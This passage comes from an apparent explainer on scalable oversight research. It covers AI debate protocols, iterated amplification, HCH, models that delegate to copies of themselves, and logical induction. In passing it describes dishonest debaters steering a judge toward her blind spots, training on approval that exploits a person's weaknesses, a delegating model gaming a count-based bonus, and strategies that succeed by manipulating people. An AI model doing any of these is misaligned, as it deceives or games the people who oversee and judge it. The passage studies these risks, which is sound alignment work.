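Barnes described one rule that helps with a related trick. The organisers keep a copy of each debater from earlier in the debate and question it, which exposes a debater who changes their story. But this wouldn't expose Alice, who can give the same answers every time because she doesn't know where the flaw is and so has nothing to hide.

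One way to avoid this problem is to limit debates to arguments that an honest debater can feasibly check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* does this for questions that can be answered by a known step-by-step procedure, which may include consulting a person. In the simplest version, Alice claims that a program will output 1 after a million steps, and Bob disagrees. They narrow the dispute by repeatedly halving the run, as in the debate about prime numbers. Alice states what the computer's memory would contain at the halfway point, and Bob chooses one of the halves. When only two neighbouring steps remain, the judge checks whether the program goes from one to the other.

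If Alice's claim is false, Bob can always win. He runs the program himself to find out which of her statements are true. The starting point is right and her final result is wrong, so he chooses the first half if her midpoint is wrong and the second half if it is right. Either way, the remaining part begins with a true statement and ends with a false one. After twenty halvings, only a single step remains, and the judge can see that the program doesn't lead from the true statement to the false one.

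The full theorem covers any problem that a program with access to random numbers can solve in $T$ steps. The honest debater's work grows like $T \log T$, only slightly faster than the work of solving the problem directly. The human judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the program runs, and her answers may vary at random. The honest debater wins significantly more often than the dishonest one, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

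Bob can find the flaw because he can run the whole program. He may have no such program for the 1,000 steps about the barrier, and the result doesn't give him a way to find the mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves obfuscated arguments to future work, along with questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different game, *prover-estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

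Suppose her argument has 100 steps and Bob gives each a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has the same 37% chance as the tree that needed 100 right answers, so Anna has no reason to accept the conclusion. To beat Bob, Alice would have to know which of his estimates are wrong. If she doesn't know where the flaw is, that now counts against her. The three researchers proved that under certain conditions an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to the opponent's.

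The main condition is that true claims have *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of their steps change slightly. Otherwise Bob could take one percentage point off each step of a correct 100-step proof and make its conclusion look doubtful too. Alice does better with several separate reasons that would each be enough, much as she did when Bob was allowed to rewrite some of Anna's answers. Nobody knows how many important questions have arguments like that. A long mathematical proof often has only one line of reasoning, and every step has to hold.

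Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) then studied how much of a debate the judge has to look at. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. For the problems that debate can settle efficiently in theory, they found that this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits.

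This is encouraging if Anna's time is the main constraint, although a count of bits doesn't show how hard each one is to judge. It also makes the result depend heavily on very few judgements. In the debate about the million-step program, the outcome can depend on whether she understands one step. If she reliably misunderstands that kind of step, Alice only needs to steer the debate towards it.

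## Learning to break questions down from examples and rewards

In a debate, the debaters break the question down for Anna, but they must first learn how. A machine can learn to split questions by copying examples, or by trying many ways and getting a reward when one works. Christiano and colleagues used examples in their 2018 experiments. Researchers who now train language models to delegate use examples, rewards or both.

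### The algorithm of 2018

The 2018 system does four things at once. It records how the person answers questions with help from the assistant $X$, and trains the second model, $H'$, to predict the person's sub-questions and final answers. It also uses $H'$ and $X$ together to answer many more questions without the person, and trains $X$ to give those answers directly.

One of the five toy tasks amounts to the following. Sixty-four children are playing with a ball. Each child always throws to the same child, and no two throw to the same one. If Ben starts, who has the ball after 13 throws? If $\sigma(x)$ is the child that $x$ throws to, a simple rule cuts the number of throws in half:

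$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

The rule first has $X$ find who has the ball six throws after Ben. If $X$ answers Carla, the rule has $X$ find who has the ball six throws after Carla. If $X$ answers Dan, the rule looks up who Dan throws to, and that child is the answer. $X$ only has to answer questions about six throws, which it can learn to do from answers about three.

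In the shortest-path task, the rule for finding the first step on the shortest route from one point to another is to put that same question to $X$ and compare the answer with a second suggestion, which is sometimes a random neighbouring point. The rule checks that both suggestions are neighbours and picks the one closer to the destination. Asking $X$ the same question is circular, like Anna's loop between the total cost and the cost per metre, where nobody ever opened the cost tables. Here, though, the random suggestions stop a bad answer from being repeated for ever, because one of them will eventually be closer to the destination and replace it.

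$X$ learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. Generating the training data roughly doubled the computation per question. The system consulted the splitting rule between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. At fifteen minutes each, 24,000 consultations would take Anna 6,000 hours, while writing ten million answers would take her 2.5 million hours. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more examples.

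The researchers wrote the splitting rules themselves before training began. $H'$ learned to copy those rules, and $X$ learned the answers they led to. If the rule for the ball game had left out the extra throw for odd numbers, $X$ would have learned wrong answers just as efficiently. Christiano and colleagues remark that with an outside measure of a good answer, nobody would need a person to propose decompositions, because an AI system could search for the ones that worked best.

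### Copying Anna, or rewarding what she approves of

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the copying version *imitative amplification*. If Anna never asks how long the flood records are, a model that imitates her faithfully won't produce that question either.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. The model tries an answer $a$, which it gives with probability $p(a)$, and the amplified person scores it. If the score is $r$, training changes the model in the direction

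$$r\,\nabla \log p(a),$$

so answers with high scores become more likely compared with the others. Nobody has to demonstrate the best answer, as long as the model tries it at some point and the person then gives it a high score.

William Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) compared the two methods in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. His main point for Anna's problem is that choosing a sub-question is itself a question. The reward for answering "What would be the most useful thing to find out about this barrier?" can be how useful Anna finds the reply. A model that tries many sub-questions may produce "How many years of records do the engineers have?", and if Anna sees why this matters, training makes the model more likely to produce it again. The system can then become better at breaking questions down than the people it first learned from.

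But if Anna thinks the length of the records is a technicality, she gives the question a low score and the model learns to avoid it. If she is impressed by sub-questions that produce long replies, the model learns to ask those. The model can therefore learn a strategy from rewards that Anna doesn't have herself, but only if she approves of it when she sees it.

William_S expected imitation to produce fewer surprises and, when the human examples are good, to learn faster because the model doesn't have to explore. He expected learning from rewards to do better when the examples are poor or hard to copy exactly. He was most optimistic about combining the two, with some limit on how far the model may drift from the behavior of the people who gave the examples.

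In the comments, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected that what he called imitation wasn't imitation. In his version, the model samples answers and learns to give the one that the amplified person rates highest. Shah's version would copy only the answers that the amplified person actually gives. William_S replied that a person in the tree is free to carry out such a search, and an imitation would copy the search too. One could tell people to search less, but this might be hard to do without making the system less capable. Wei Dai feared that long training on Anna's approval would eventually find answers that exploit her weaknesses, and so imitation doesn't automatically protect her from such answers.

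### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first published in 2017, compares amplification with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. The program learns to suggest moves and estimate who will win from a given board position. Before it plays a move, it runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the suggestions and estimates to explore how the game might continue. The program then learns to suggest the move that the search chose. Better suggestions make the next search stronger, which gives the program better moves to learn from.

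In this comparison, the search corresponds to Anna working with her assistants, and the learned suggestions correspond to $X$. AlphaGo Zero learns where to look, but the programmers wrote the search procedure and training never changes it. It is therefore a good parallel to the 2018 experiments, where the splitting rule was also fixed, but not an example of a system discovering how to split up a problem.

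One commenter pointed out that somebody wins every game of Go, even if both players move at random. If the program is wrong about who is ahead, the results of finished games will correct it, whereas Anna's question has no such result. Someone who replied agreed that AlphaGo Zero is therefore more likely than amplification to be stable. According to OpenAI, AlphaGo Zero reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one from scratch.

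Christiano hoped that letting a well-meaning system think longer might make it both more capable and better aligned. He did not suggest using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world, which he thought would not keep a system aligned. In a discussion published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that we at least understand tree search. He also rejected the general assumption that a system made of aligned parts is aligned, because each part could carry out one step of an optimisation method without understanding the method's purpose.

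### Language models that call copies of themselves

By 2024, researchers were letting language models decide how to split a task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long document in a programming environment instead of having the model read it all at once. The model sees the document's length and a short extract. It then writes code that picks out passages and calls a language model on each, and those calls can make further calls, up to a set depth.

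In one test, the model has to compare nearly all pairs of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, 58 with one level of sub-calls and 76 with three. The average cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.39. But on a related test that involves single entries rather than pairs, the open model Qwen3-Coder fell from 48 with one level to 32 with three. Its code often had errors, and with more levels the code from its sub-calls had them too.

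GPT-5 managed this without any training in delegation, but another of their experiments shows how much a missing strategy can matter. They gave GPT-5.2 problems made up of many linked sub-problems. In mathematics, it solved 26% on its own, only 5.6% when it could write code and call copies of itself, and 32% when it had those tools plus hints about how to break the problems down. Across all subjects, the scores were 39%, 51% and 66%. The improvement from the second score to the third came from the strategy in the hints, which people had supplied.

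*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) offers an explanation. Language models first learn to continue text, and their later training doesn't teach them how to divide up a long document. Reward could only fix this slowly, because it can't strengthen a strategy until the model tries it. If each training step samples 128 attempts, a model that finds a useful way of splitting the task once in 10,000 attempts will do so about once every 78 steps. At once in ten million attempts, the average wait is about 78,000 steps. *Trained Agentic Context Management* concludes that exploration is too weak at modest computing budgets, so its model learns the strategy from examples instead.

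The examples can come from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 selected transcripts in which a much larger model had split up tasks. The small model's results on four unrelated tasks improved by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) starts the same way, with checked examples from a teacher, then uses reinforcement learning on the hard problems that remain. In both cases the student begins with the teacher's habits, as $H'$ begins with Anna's.

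### What rewards add, and what they cost

Some models already split tasks well enough for rewards to work without examples. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a single model that can launch copies of itself, which can launch further copies. Every copy earns a reward for its own task, plus an optional bonus if the $n$ copies it launched directly succeed:

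$$R = s + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

Here $s$ is the copy's own success (between 0 and 1), the $s_i$ are the successes of the copies it launched, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus.

The formula uses the average because rewarding the number of successful copies encourages needless delegation. In one experiment, the researchers based the bonus on that number and set $\lambda$ to 0.4. A copy that failed at its own task but launched ten others that succeeded at trivial jobs would then receive a reward of 4, while one that solved its task alone would receive 1. The model launched more and more copies on easy, unnecessary jobs, and its success rate collapsed after 40 training steps. With the average, the failing copy would receive only 0.4. However, a copy that can solve its task alone would still receive 1.4 instead of 1 if it also launched one copy that succeeded at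 a pointless job. The researchers left the bonus out when the model already delegated enough.

They compared this model with the same starting model, also trained by reinforcement learning but without the ability to launch copies:

| Task | Trained to work alone | Trained to delegate | Average time where both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting puzzles | 20% | 88% | 180 s alone, 73 s delegating |
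| Questions about long game transcripts | 20% | 32% | 13 s alone, 175 s delegating |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 13 s alone, 233 s delegating |

The crafting result is the most impressive, because both models had trained only on puzzles of medium difficulty. Delegation took nearly three times as many steps there but less time, because most copies worked in parallel. In web research, each search depends on the one before, so the copies had to wait for each other. That test also had only 50 questions, so the gap is 12 correct answers versus 20.

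Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *General learned delegation by clones*, report a smaller gain. They taught a model with four billion parameters to launch copies of itself, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 83% on long arithmetic problems and from 50% to 57% on a set of hard mathematics problems. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, its accuracy stayed at 47%, although it used less than half as much text. A version of the same model that works through problems at length has a reported AIME score of 81%.

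It is also hard to decide which copies deserve the credit. Li and colleagues reward every copy according to the final answer, so a copy that calculates its part correctly is penalized if the last copy adds up the parts wrongly. They had to ignore copies that returned no readable answer, because otherwise five of eight training runs left the model worse than before training. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead assigns credit to each helper's report and holds the main model responsible for the final result. It reports improvements on five benchmarks with two families of models.

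Delegation may carry over to harder problems partly because each copy sees only its own task. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models that see everything written so far with models that start each sub-problem without seeing the earlier work. Given enough data, both do well on problems like the ones in training. On somewhat longer problems, the accuracy of the models that see everything collapses, while the others stay accurate. For example, if an intermediate result always equalled the final answer during training, a model that can see that result may learn to copy it, and then fail when the two differ. A model that can't see the earlier work can't take this shortcut.

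This casts some doubt on an advantage that Christiano and colleagues claimed for distillation, where $X$ learns only from questions and final answers and may find its own shortcuts. A shortcut that works on ordinary floods could fail on rare ones. But Yang and colleagues studied models that write out their steps, so their result doesn't show how often distillation would fail this way.

The rewards in these experiments ultimately depend on questions with known answers. Gandhi and colleagues use another language model to judge some of the copies, but they score the main task's answer against the correct one. They also note that most of their sub-tasks look like smaller versions of the whole task, as with Anna's lists of numbers. The flood barrier question needs different kinds of work, and nobody knows the correct answer.

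A researcher could partly solve this by choosing rivers with 300 years of records, showing the model only 30 of those years, and rewarding it for predicting the largest flood in the other 270. The model might then learn a statistical method that Anna has never heard of, and its reward wouldn't depend on her approval. She would still have to decide how much to trust the method for a flood that comes once in 500 years.

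### Does reliance on rewards show a limit?

Wei Dai has suggested that we may learn something about amplification from how AI companies train their models. His impression was that they rely mainly on reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. If a language model, which has learned from nearly everything people have written, could become arbitrarily capable by consulting itself and learning from the results, companies could simply let it do that instead. He asked whether his impression was wrong and, if not, whether the weakness lies in language models, in human reasoning (so that HCH was never going to work), or in reasoning in general.

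The companies' choice is only weak evidence. If a program can check the answers, it makes sense to use it, even if amplification would also work, but more slowly. Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification for tasks that have no such check. On tasks that do have one, they were content to roughly match ordinary training. Reinforcement learning also partly resembles amplification, because the model works on a problem at length and then learns to reach the successful answer more directly. But the check determines which answers count as successful, and without it the model could just as easily learn to reach wrong answers more quickly.

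The delegation experiments suggest a weakness in current models. GPT-5.2 did much better with hints that people could write, so in that case human reasoning could supply something the model lacked. Training improved delegation in other models, so some of the weakness is fixable. But people already know how to check the answers to all these tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether human reasoning would be insufficient for problems that nobody can solve.

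Amplification is also limited by the available evidence, however well anyone reasons. Suppose Anna wants to know whether a certain height of flood has a yearly chance of 1 in 500 or 1 in 100, and she knows only that none occurred in thirty years. If the years are independent, this happens 94% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. Her record favours the rarer flood by only about 1.3 to 1, and consulting more copies of her can't strengthen that evidence. A tree of Annas could work out what further evidence they need, but someone has to find older records, study the traces that past floods left in the riverbank, or get data from similar rivers.

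Finding a missing proof doesn't depend on observations in this way, so mathematics is a good place to test Wei Dai's suggestion. Researchers could let a model consult copies of itself, train it on the resulting answers, and repeat this for many rounds without any outside reward, using known correct answers only to measure progress. The 2018 experiments came close to this, but they began with rules for splitting questions that the researchers knew to be right. If a model that had to find its own rules stopped improving until a mathematician gave it a hint, it would have lacked a strategy that people already had. If no mathematician could help, that would be some evidence for a limit in human reasoning, though it could also mean that nobody had found the right hint yet.

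## How a system can learn which answering strategies to trust

The systems that learned to delegate from rewards needed someone to check their answers. Abram Demski has outlined a theory of this kind of learning, in which many answering strategies compete and the successful ones gain influence. The theory connects HCH to *logical induction*, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can improve its beliefs about mathematics. Demski combined ideas from several colleagues and didn't know whether any of them would accept the whole analogy.

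### HCH as a person with an oracle

The analogy starts from the reflective oracles of Fallenstein and colleagues, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. We can think of Anna as one of these programs. When she has a sub-question, she asks the oracle what a copy of her would answer. But this oracle is too powerful to be a good model of HCH. It can give the output of any program, however long it runs, so Anna could ask it for the result of any calculation instead of asking what her copies would answer.

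Demski therefore uses a *bounded reflective oracle*, which only has to be right about programs that stay within a limit. A query consists of a program $A$ and a probability $p$, and the oracle $O$ replies

$$O(A,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A \text{ outputs 1 with probability above } p,\\ 0 & \text{if } A \text{ outputs 1 with probability below } p.\end{cases}$$

The oracle may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$, if $A$ runs for too long, or if $A$ consults it about programs that break the limit. In HCH, Anna's fifteen minutes correspond to the time limit and the cap on calls to the limit on consultations.

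A program can work out a probability from these yes-or-no replies. The first query tests whether the probability is above ½, the second tests whether it is above ¼ or ¾, depending on the first reply, and so on. Ten queries narrow it to an interval about a thousandth wide.

HCH is then a program that simulates Anna and lets her consult the oracle only about further simulations of herself. Conversely, Anna can carry out any program that uses the oracle, assuming she can follow instructions without mistakes. Whenever the program makes a query, she asks a copy of herself to carry out the queried program and report back.

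Even a bounded oracle can do a lot with one query. Suppose a program places dominoes on a board at random and outputs 1 if they cover it. Anna can find out whether any arrangement works by asking the oracle whether the program's chance of outputting 1 is above some tiny threshold, smaller than the chance of hitting any particular arrangement. But access to the oracle isn't enough, because she also has to think of writing that program. Demski wants a system to learn how to use the oracle.

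### Betting on statements that nobody has proved

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) begins with a gap in probability theory. The theory describes how to learn from observations, such as seeing a coin land heads, but not how someone gets better at answering by thinking. For example, someone unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 could settle the question by thinking more, without any new observation. But probability theory requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as likely as $A$. If the digit is a 7, then any true statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly rational reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before working it out.

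Their alternative treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a public list of proved statements. *Traders* are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices so far. A trader is *efficient* if its running time on day $n$ grows only as a polynomial in $n$.

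Suppose the market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. By day 100 it has paid $50 for shares worth $100. We say this trader *exploits* the market, because its risk is limited but its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day.

More exactly, let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, and let $W$ be a labelling of statements as true or false that fits everything proved by day $n$. Then $W(T_1+\dots+T_n)$ is the trader's profit or loss if $W$ is correct. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days $n$ and all such $W$, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

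A trader doesn't need to know what is true to make money. If shares in a conjecture cost 30 cents and shares in its negation cost 50 cents, it can buy one of each for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1. Another trader may notice that all statements of a certain form turn out to be provable, and buy shares in the ones that nobody has proved yet. If the prices never reflected this pattern, that trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to learn every such pattern that an efficient program can find, often long before the statements are proved. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being a 7.

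*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a shorter account of the same theory and presents it as a partial solution to the problem that nobody knows all the consequences of what they know.

### How an algorithm sets the prices

Such prices might seem impossible because of statements like "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". This statement is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money at any price.

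Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must then be a price in between at which it does neither. The same reasoning led to the coin-flipping assistant in the case where Anna always contradicted it.

Their algorithm has three parts:

1. It gives each trader a budget of $b$ dollars and scales down any order that could lose more than that. It does this for every whole number $b$.
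2. It adds all the orders together into one large trader, with a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ for trader number $k$ with budget $b$. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, so each day requires only a finite calculation.
3. It searches for prices at which the large trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

The large trader can never gain more than $1 in total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …). If one small trader could gain without limit, the large trader would get a fixed fraction of those gains, and the other small traders could lose at most $2 between them, so the large trader would gain without limit too. Since it can't, no efficient trader exploits the prices.

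### A market of answering strategies

*Bounded oracle induction* is a version of this in which each trader is a strategy for using a bounded oracle. The market's answer to a question is a weighted mixture of the strategies' answers, and feedback on some of the questions shifts the weights. Because the market is a program that uses the oracle, strategies can look up its answer before answering. One strategy may slightly correct that answer, while another works out an answer from scratch.

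We can see the basic idea in a simpler system that learns by Bayes' theorem. Suppose it sees thirty years of records for a river, and has to predict whether the next 270 years brought a higher flood than any in those thirty. It starts with three strategies, all with equal weight:

- *Counting* reasons that, if all years are alike, the highest flood in 300 years is equally likely to fall in any of them. So there is a 90% chance that it falls outside the thirty years on record.
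- *Undecided* always says 50%.
- *Record* assumes that the river has already come close to its limit, and says 20%. This resembles what Anna did when she reported 4.1 metres for the 500-year flood.

Historians then check three rivers, and each time there was a higher flood. If strategy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gave the true answer a probability of $q_i$, its new weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,q_i}{\sum_j w_j\,q_j}.$$

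| | Counting | Undecided | Record | Mixture's probability of a higher flood on the next river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 53% |
| After one river | 56.3% | 31.3% | 12.5% | 69% |
| After two | 73.6% | 22.7% | 3.6% | 78% |
| After three | 84.6% | 14.5% | 0.9% | 84% |

After three questions, the system relies mostly on Counting, and nobody had to approve of the argument about 300 years. But Counting had to be among the candidates from the start.

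The full algorithm removes that requirement by treating every program as a candidate and giving shorter ones more weight. Each day it can run only the programs that finish within that day's time limit, but the limit grows. It will therefore eventually run a good method for rare floods, if some program can carry it out.

The full algorithm also adjusts the weights differently. Each strategy starts as a series of copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and weights of ½, ¼, ⅛, and so on. A copy bets $1 on every question and receives $q/m$ dollars back, where $q$ is the probability the copy assigned to the true answer and $m$ is the probability the market assigned to it. A copy with less than $1 left can't cover the next bet, so it repeats the market's answer.

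If we apply these rules to the three rivers, Counting gains $1.44, Undecided loses $0.53 and Record loses $2.01. Undecided's $1 copy has dropped out, and so have Record's $1, $2 and $3 copies. Counting now has 62% of the weight among the copies still playing, compared with 85% under Bayes' theorem.

These bets don't reward strategies for giving their honest probabilities. Suppose a strategy expects a higher flood with 70% probability, and the market says 60%. If it bets in line with its beliefs, it gets back about $1.04 on average for each dollar, but if it bets the whole dollar on a higher flood, it gets back about $1.17. A successful strategy's bets therefore push the market in the right direction, but they aren't good answers by themselves, and only the market's price is meant to be one.

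The proofs in *Oracle Induction Proofs* concern strategies that run within the time limit, none of which can exploit the market. Most of the arguments about ordinary logical inductors apply directly, but two need new traders, and the existence of suitable ones was only conjectured. If such traders exist, bounded oracle induction has all the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for ordinary logical inductors.

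### Can a strategy consult a market as large as itself?

One of Demski's readers doubted that strategies could look up the market's answer. The reader understood that a program with a bounded oracle can use it only on programs with smaller oracles. The market has to run the strategies, so it would be too large for any of them to consult.

This would be right if every consultation had to use a smaller budget, as in the finite version of HCH. But *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* sets a weaker condition. If a program has limit $n_0$ and asks about a program with limit $n_1$, it only needs

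$$n_1 \le n_0.$$

The limit may stay the same, so the market and the strategies can consult each other. A tree of these consultations would never end. Instead, the oracle has to give mutually consistent answers to all the queries, and there may be more than one such set of answers.

Demski describes the bound as a limit on the size of the tree of calls, which gives a finite version of HCH that could in principle run from top to bottom. Bounded oracle induction instead needs the version in which HCH is a solution to an equation. In the finite version, a strategy could still consult a smaller market, such as one from an earlier day, but it would not be correcting the market it belongs to.

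The recent paper *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* reports that some reflective oracles without a bound are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers and eventually settle on the right ones, though nobody can tell when it has. This matters less for bounded oracles, which a program can compute outright. According to the paper, it is also hard to justify assuming that all players in a game use the same oracle. Independent people or companies would have no obvious way to agree on one. But the designer of a bounded oracle inductor can give the same oracle to the market and all its strategies.

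### HCH as a single day

On any one day, the market's strategies and their weights are fixed. The market's answers depend on the strategies' answers, and vice versa, and they all have to be consistent with one another. Demski sees HCH the same way, as a "freeze-frame" of logical induction, because HCH's answers are the ones a person gives when consulting HCH. The whole process counts as one moment of thought, even if thousands of copies of Anna work for thousands of hours.

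The next day, feedback changes the weights, and the market settles on different answers. In the river example, the mixture starts at 53% and would stay there however often it consulted itself. It reaches 84% only after feedback on three rivers. If Anna takes a statistics course in March, her February HCH and her April HCH correspond to the market on two different days.

The two ideas of amplification are therefore hard to compare directly. HCH describes what many copies of an ordinary person could work out together. The market starts every day with answers that are already a fixed point, and logical induction describes how they should improve from one day to the next. Demski suggests that we could read logical induction as a theory of what to do after reaching HCH. We would need such a theory because Anna doesn't automatically know how to approach every question, even with all her copies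 available.

The analogy is weakest where it replaces Anna with the market. Her strategy need not be a weighted mixture of programs, and she may change her mind for reasons unrelated to how well her past answers turned out.

### Trusting what one will believe later

If February's Anna could choose, should she hand over her questions to April's Anna? The definition of HCH doesn't help her decide. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about exactly this kind of trust. Leaving out a technical condition, it says that

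$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \Pr\nolimits_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

for a statement $\phi$ and a probability $p$. The symbol $\gtrsim$ allows for an error that shrinks towards zero over time.

Suppose a flood simulation would take a year to run, and a logical inductor currently gives a 30% probability that it will end with the water above six metres. By the theorem, if we condition on the inductor's probability being above 95% next year, its current probability rises to at least 95%, up to the shrinking error. This means the inductor treats its future confidence as well founded.

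A related theorem is that the system can't predict which way its beliefs will move on average. If it gives a claim a 30% probability, that might reflect a 20% chance of moving to 90% and an 80% chance of moving to 15%, since $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.3$. If it expected to be at 60% on average next year, it would already have moved to about 60%.

The technical condition deals with statements about the later beliefs themselves. An example is "next year, my probability for this statement will be below 50%". If next year's probability turns out to be 50% or more, the statement is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later belief. The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold at $p$ with a gradual one, which lets the inductor distrust its later self in such cases and trust it otherwise.

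The theorem doesn't guarantee that each later belief is more accurate than the one before. If the simulation will end above six metres, moving from 30% to 15% makes the belief less accurate, and the theorem allows that. It also guarantees nothing about the early days, and it covers only beliefs that the same inductor reaches by continuing the same process. Anna isn't a logical inductor, so she would have good reason to trust April's Anna only if something made her learning resemble the market's in the relevant ways. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for HCH.

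### Time, computing power and feedback

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". Their algorithm finds each day's prices by brute-force search, and they call its running time "abysmal". They compare the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's older ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run but which has inspired useful ways of combining many predictors.

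There is also no general way to calculate how long a logical inductor will take to learn something. Suppose we could compute a deadline by which the price of any provable statement must pass 99 cents, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. We could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. We would always find one or the other, because the price of an unprovable statement stays some distance below $1 forever. But in any theory that can describe computer programs, no program can decide which statements are provable, so no program can compute the deadlines.

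The criterion also rules out only unlimited gains. A trader may make a million dollars from bad prices before the market corrects them, and in that time a bad strategy, including one that succeeds by manipulating people, could influence many answers. The algorithm also can't concentrate on a chosen question. If Anna needs an answer about one flood barrier, she can't direct its computing power to statements about flood barriers rather than the rest of mathematics.

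A practical system might avoid some of these problems, for example by using a few hundred candidate strategies instead of every program, but it would still need feedback. Traders can profit from inconsistent prices without feedback, so they would correct a system whose figures for the barrier's total cost and cost per metre contradicted each other. But if the two figures are consistent and both wrong, no trader can reliably profit from the mistake until someone checks the cost tables.

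Records covering 300 years can show which strategies predict rare floods accurately over 270 years. Two strategies might agree on all those rivers and still disagree about a flood that comes once in 500 years, perhaps because one assumes that every river has a maximum height. Feedback from the records would then never favour one over the other, so how much each contributes to Anna's answer would depend on the starting weights, which favour shorter programs.

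## Defining an amplified person who keeps learning

HCH starts from Anna but can't learn better ways of answering, while a market of strategies can learn them but isn't a version of Anna. Demski would like a definition that takes information about a real person and specifies a better version of that person who also improves at answering. He doesn't know how to write such a definition, but it would have to do more than simulate the person thinking for longer.

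This is difficult partly because we would have to know a lot about Anna. HCH needs only a record of her answers. But logical induction improves beliefs expressed as prices, so to apply it to Anna we would need to know how she forms and revises her beliefs.

Demski complained that if people noticed a systematic flaw in HCH's reasoning, they would have no systematic way to correct it. A reader replied that a deep enough tree could correct itself. For every claim, Anna could ask her copies how much to believe it, and they could work out how to weigh all the evidence. But this works only if Anna already thinks to ask and her copies already know how to weigh evidence, which are the skills she was supposed to learn.

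### Four definitions and one flood

Suppose we ask again how high the river would rise in a once-in-500-years flood. Anna has thirty years of records and reports the highest flood among them, 4.1 metres. A sound statistical method would give 5.2 metres (both numbers are invented). An improved Anna's answer would depend on how we define improvement.

| Definition | What goes in | What counts as improvement | Who or what judges |
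|---|---|---|---|
| Longer simulation | A full model of Anna and her surroundings | Whatever she comes to think with more time | The later Anna |
| HCHs that write notes | Anna's answers after reading any set of notes | Notes that the current HCH prefers | The current HCH |
| Strategies weighted by results | A set of strategies, and questions with known answers | Better predictions on those questions | The known answers |
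| Repaired contradictions | Anna's answers, and an assumption about how she handles contradictions | Fewer ways to win money from her with certainty | Betting programs, though Anna chooses the repair |

After forty simulated years, Anna may have reinvented the statistics and answer 5.2 metres. Or she may have grown so attached to 4.1 that nothing would change her mind, which this definition would also count as an improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more careful relative of this idea in 2004, "coherent extrapolated volition". Its target is what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, more knowledgeable and more united. That directly describes the improvement we care about, whereas for HCH somebody has to argue that the improvement happens. *Position* (2026) objects that the target is of no use until someone has solved "the whole extrapolation problem" of working out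 what people would want under those conditions.

The definition based on notes is an illustration, not a published proposal. Let $\text{HCH}_N$ be an HCH in which every Anna reads the notes $N$ before she starts. The first notes $N_0$ are blank, and each HCH writes the notes for the next:

$$N_{k+1} = \text{HCH}_{N_k}(\text{“What should the next Anna read first?”})$$

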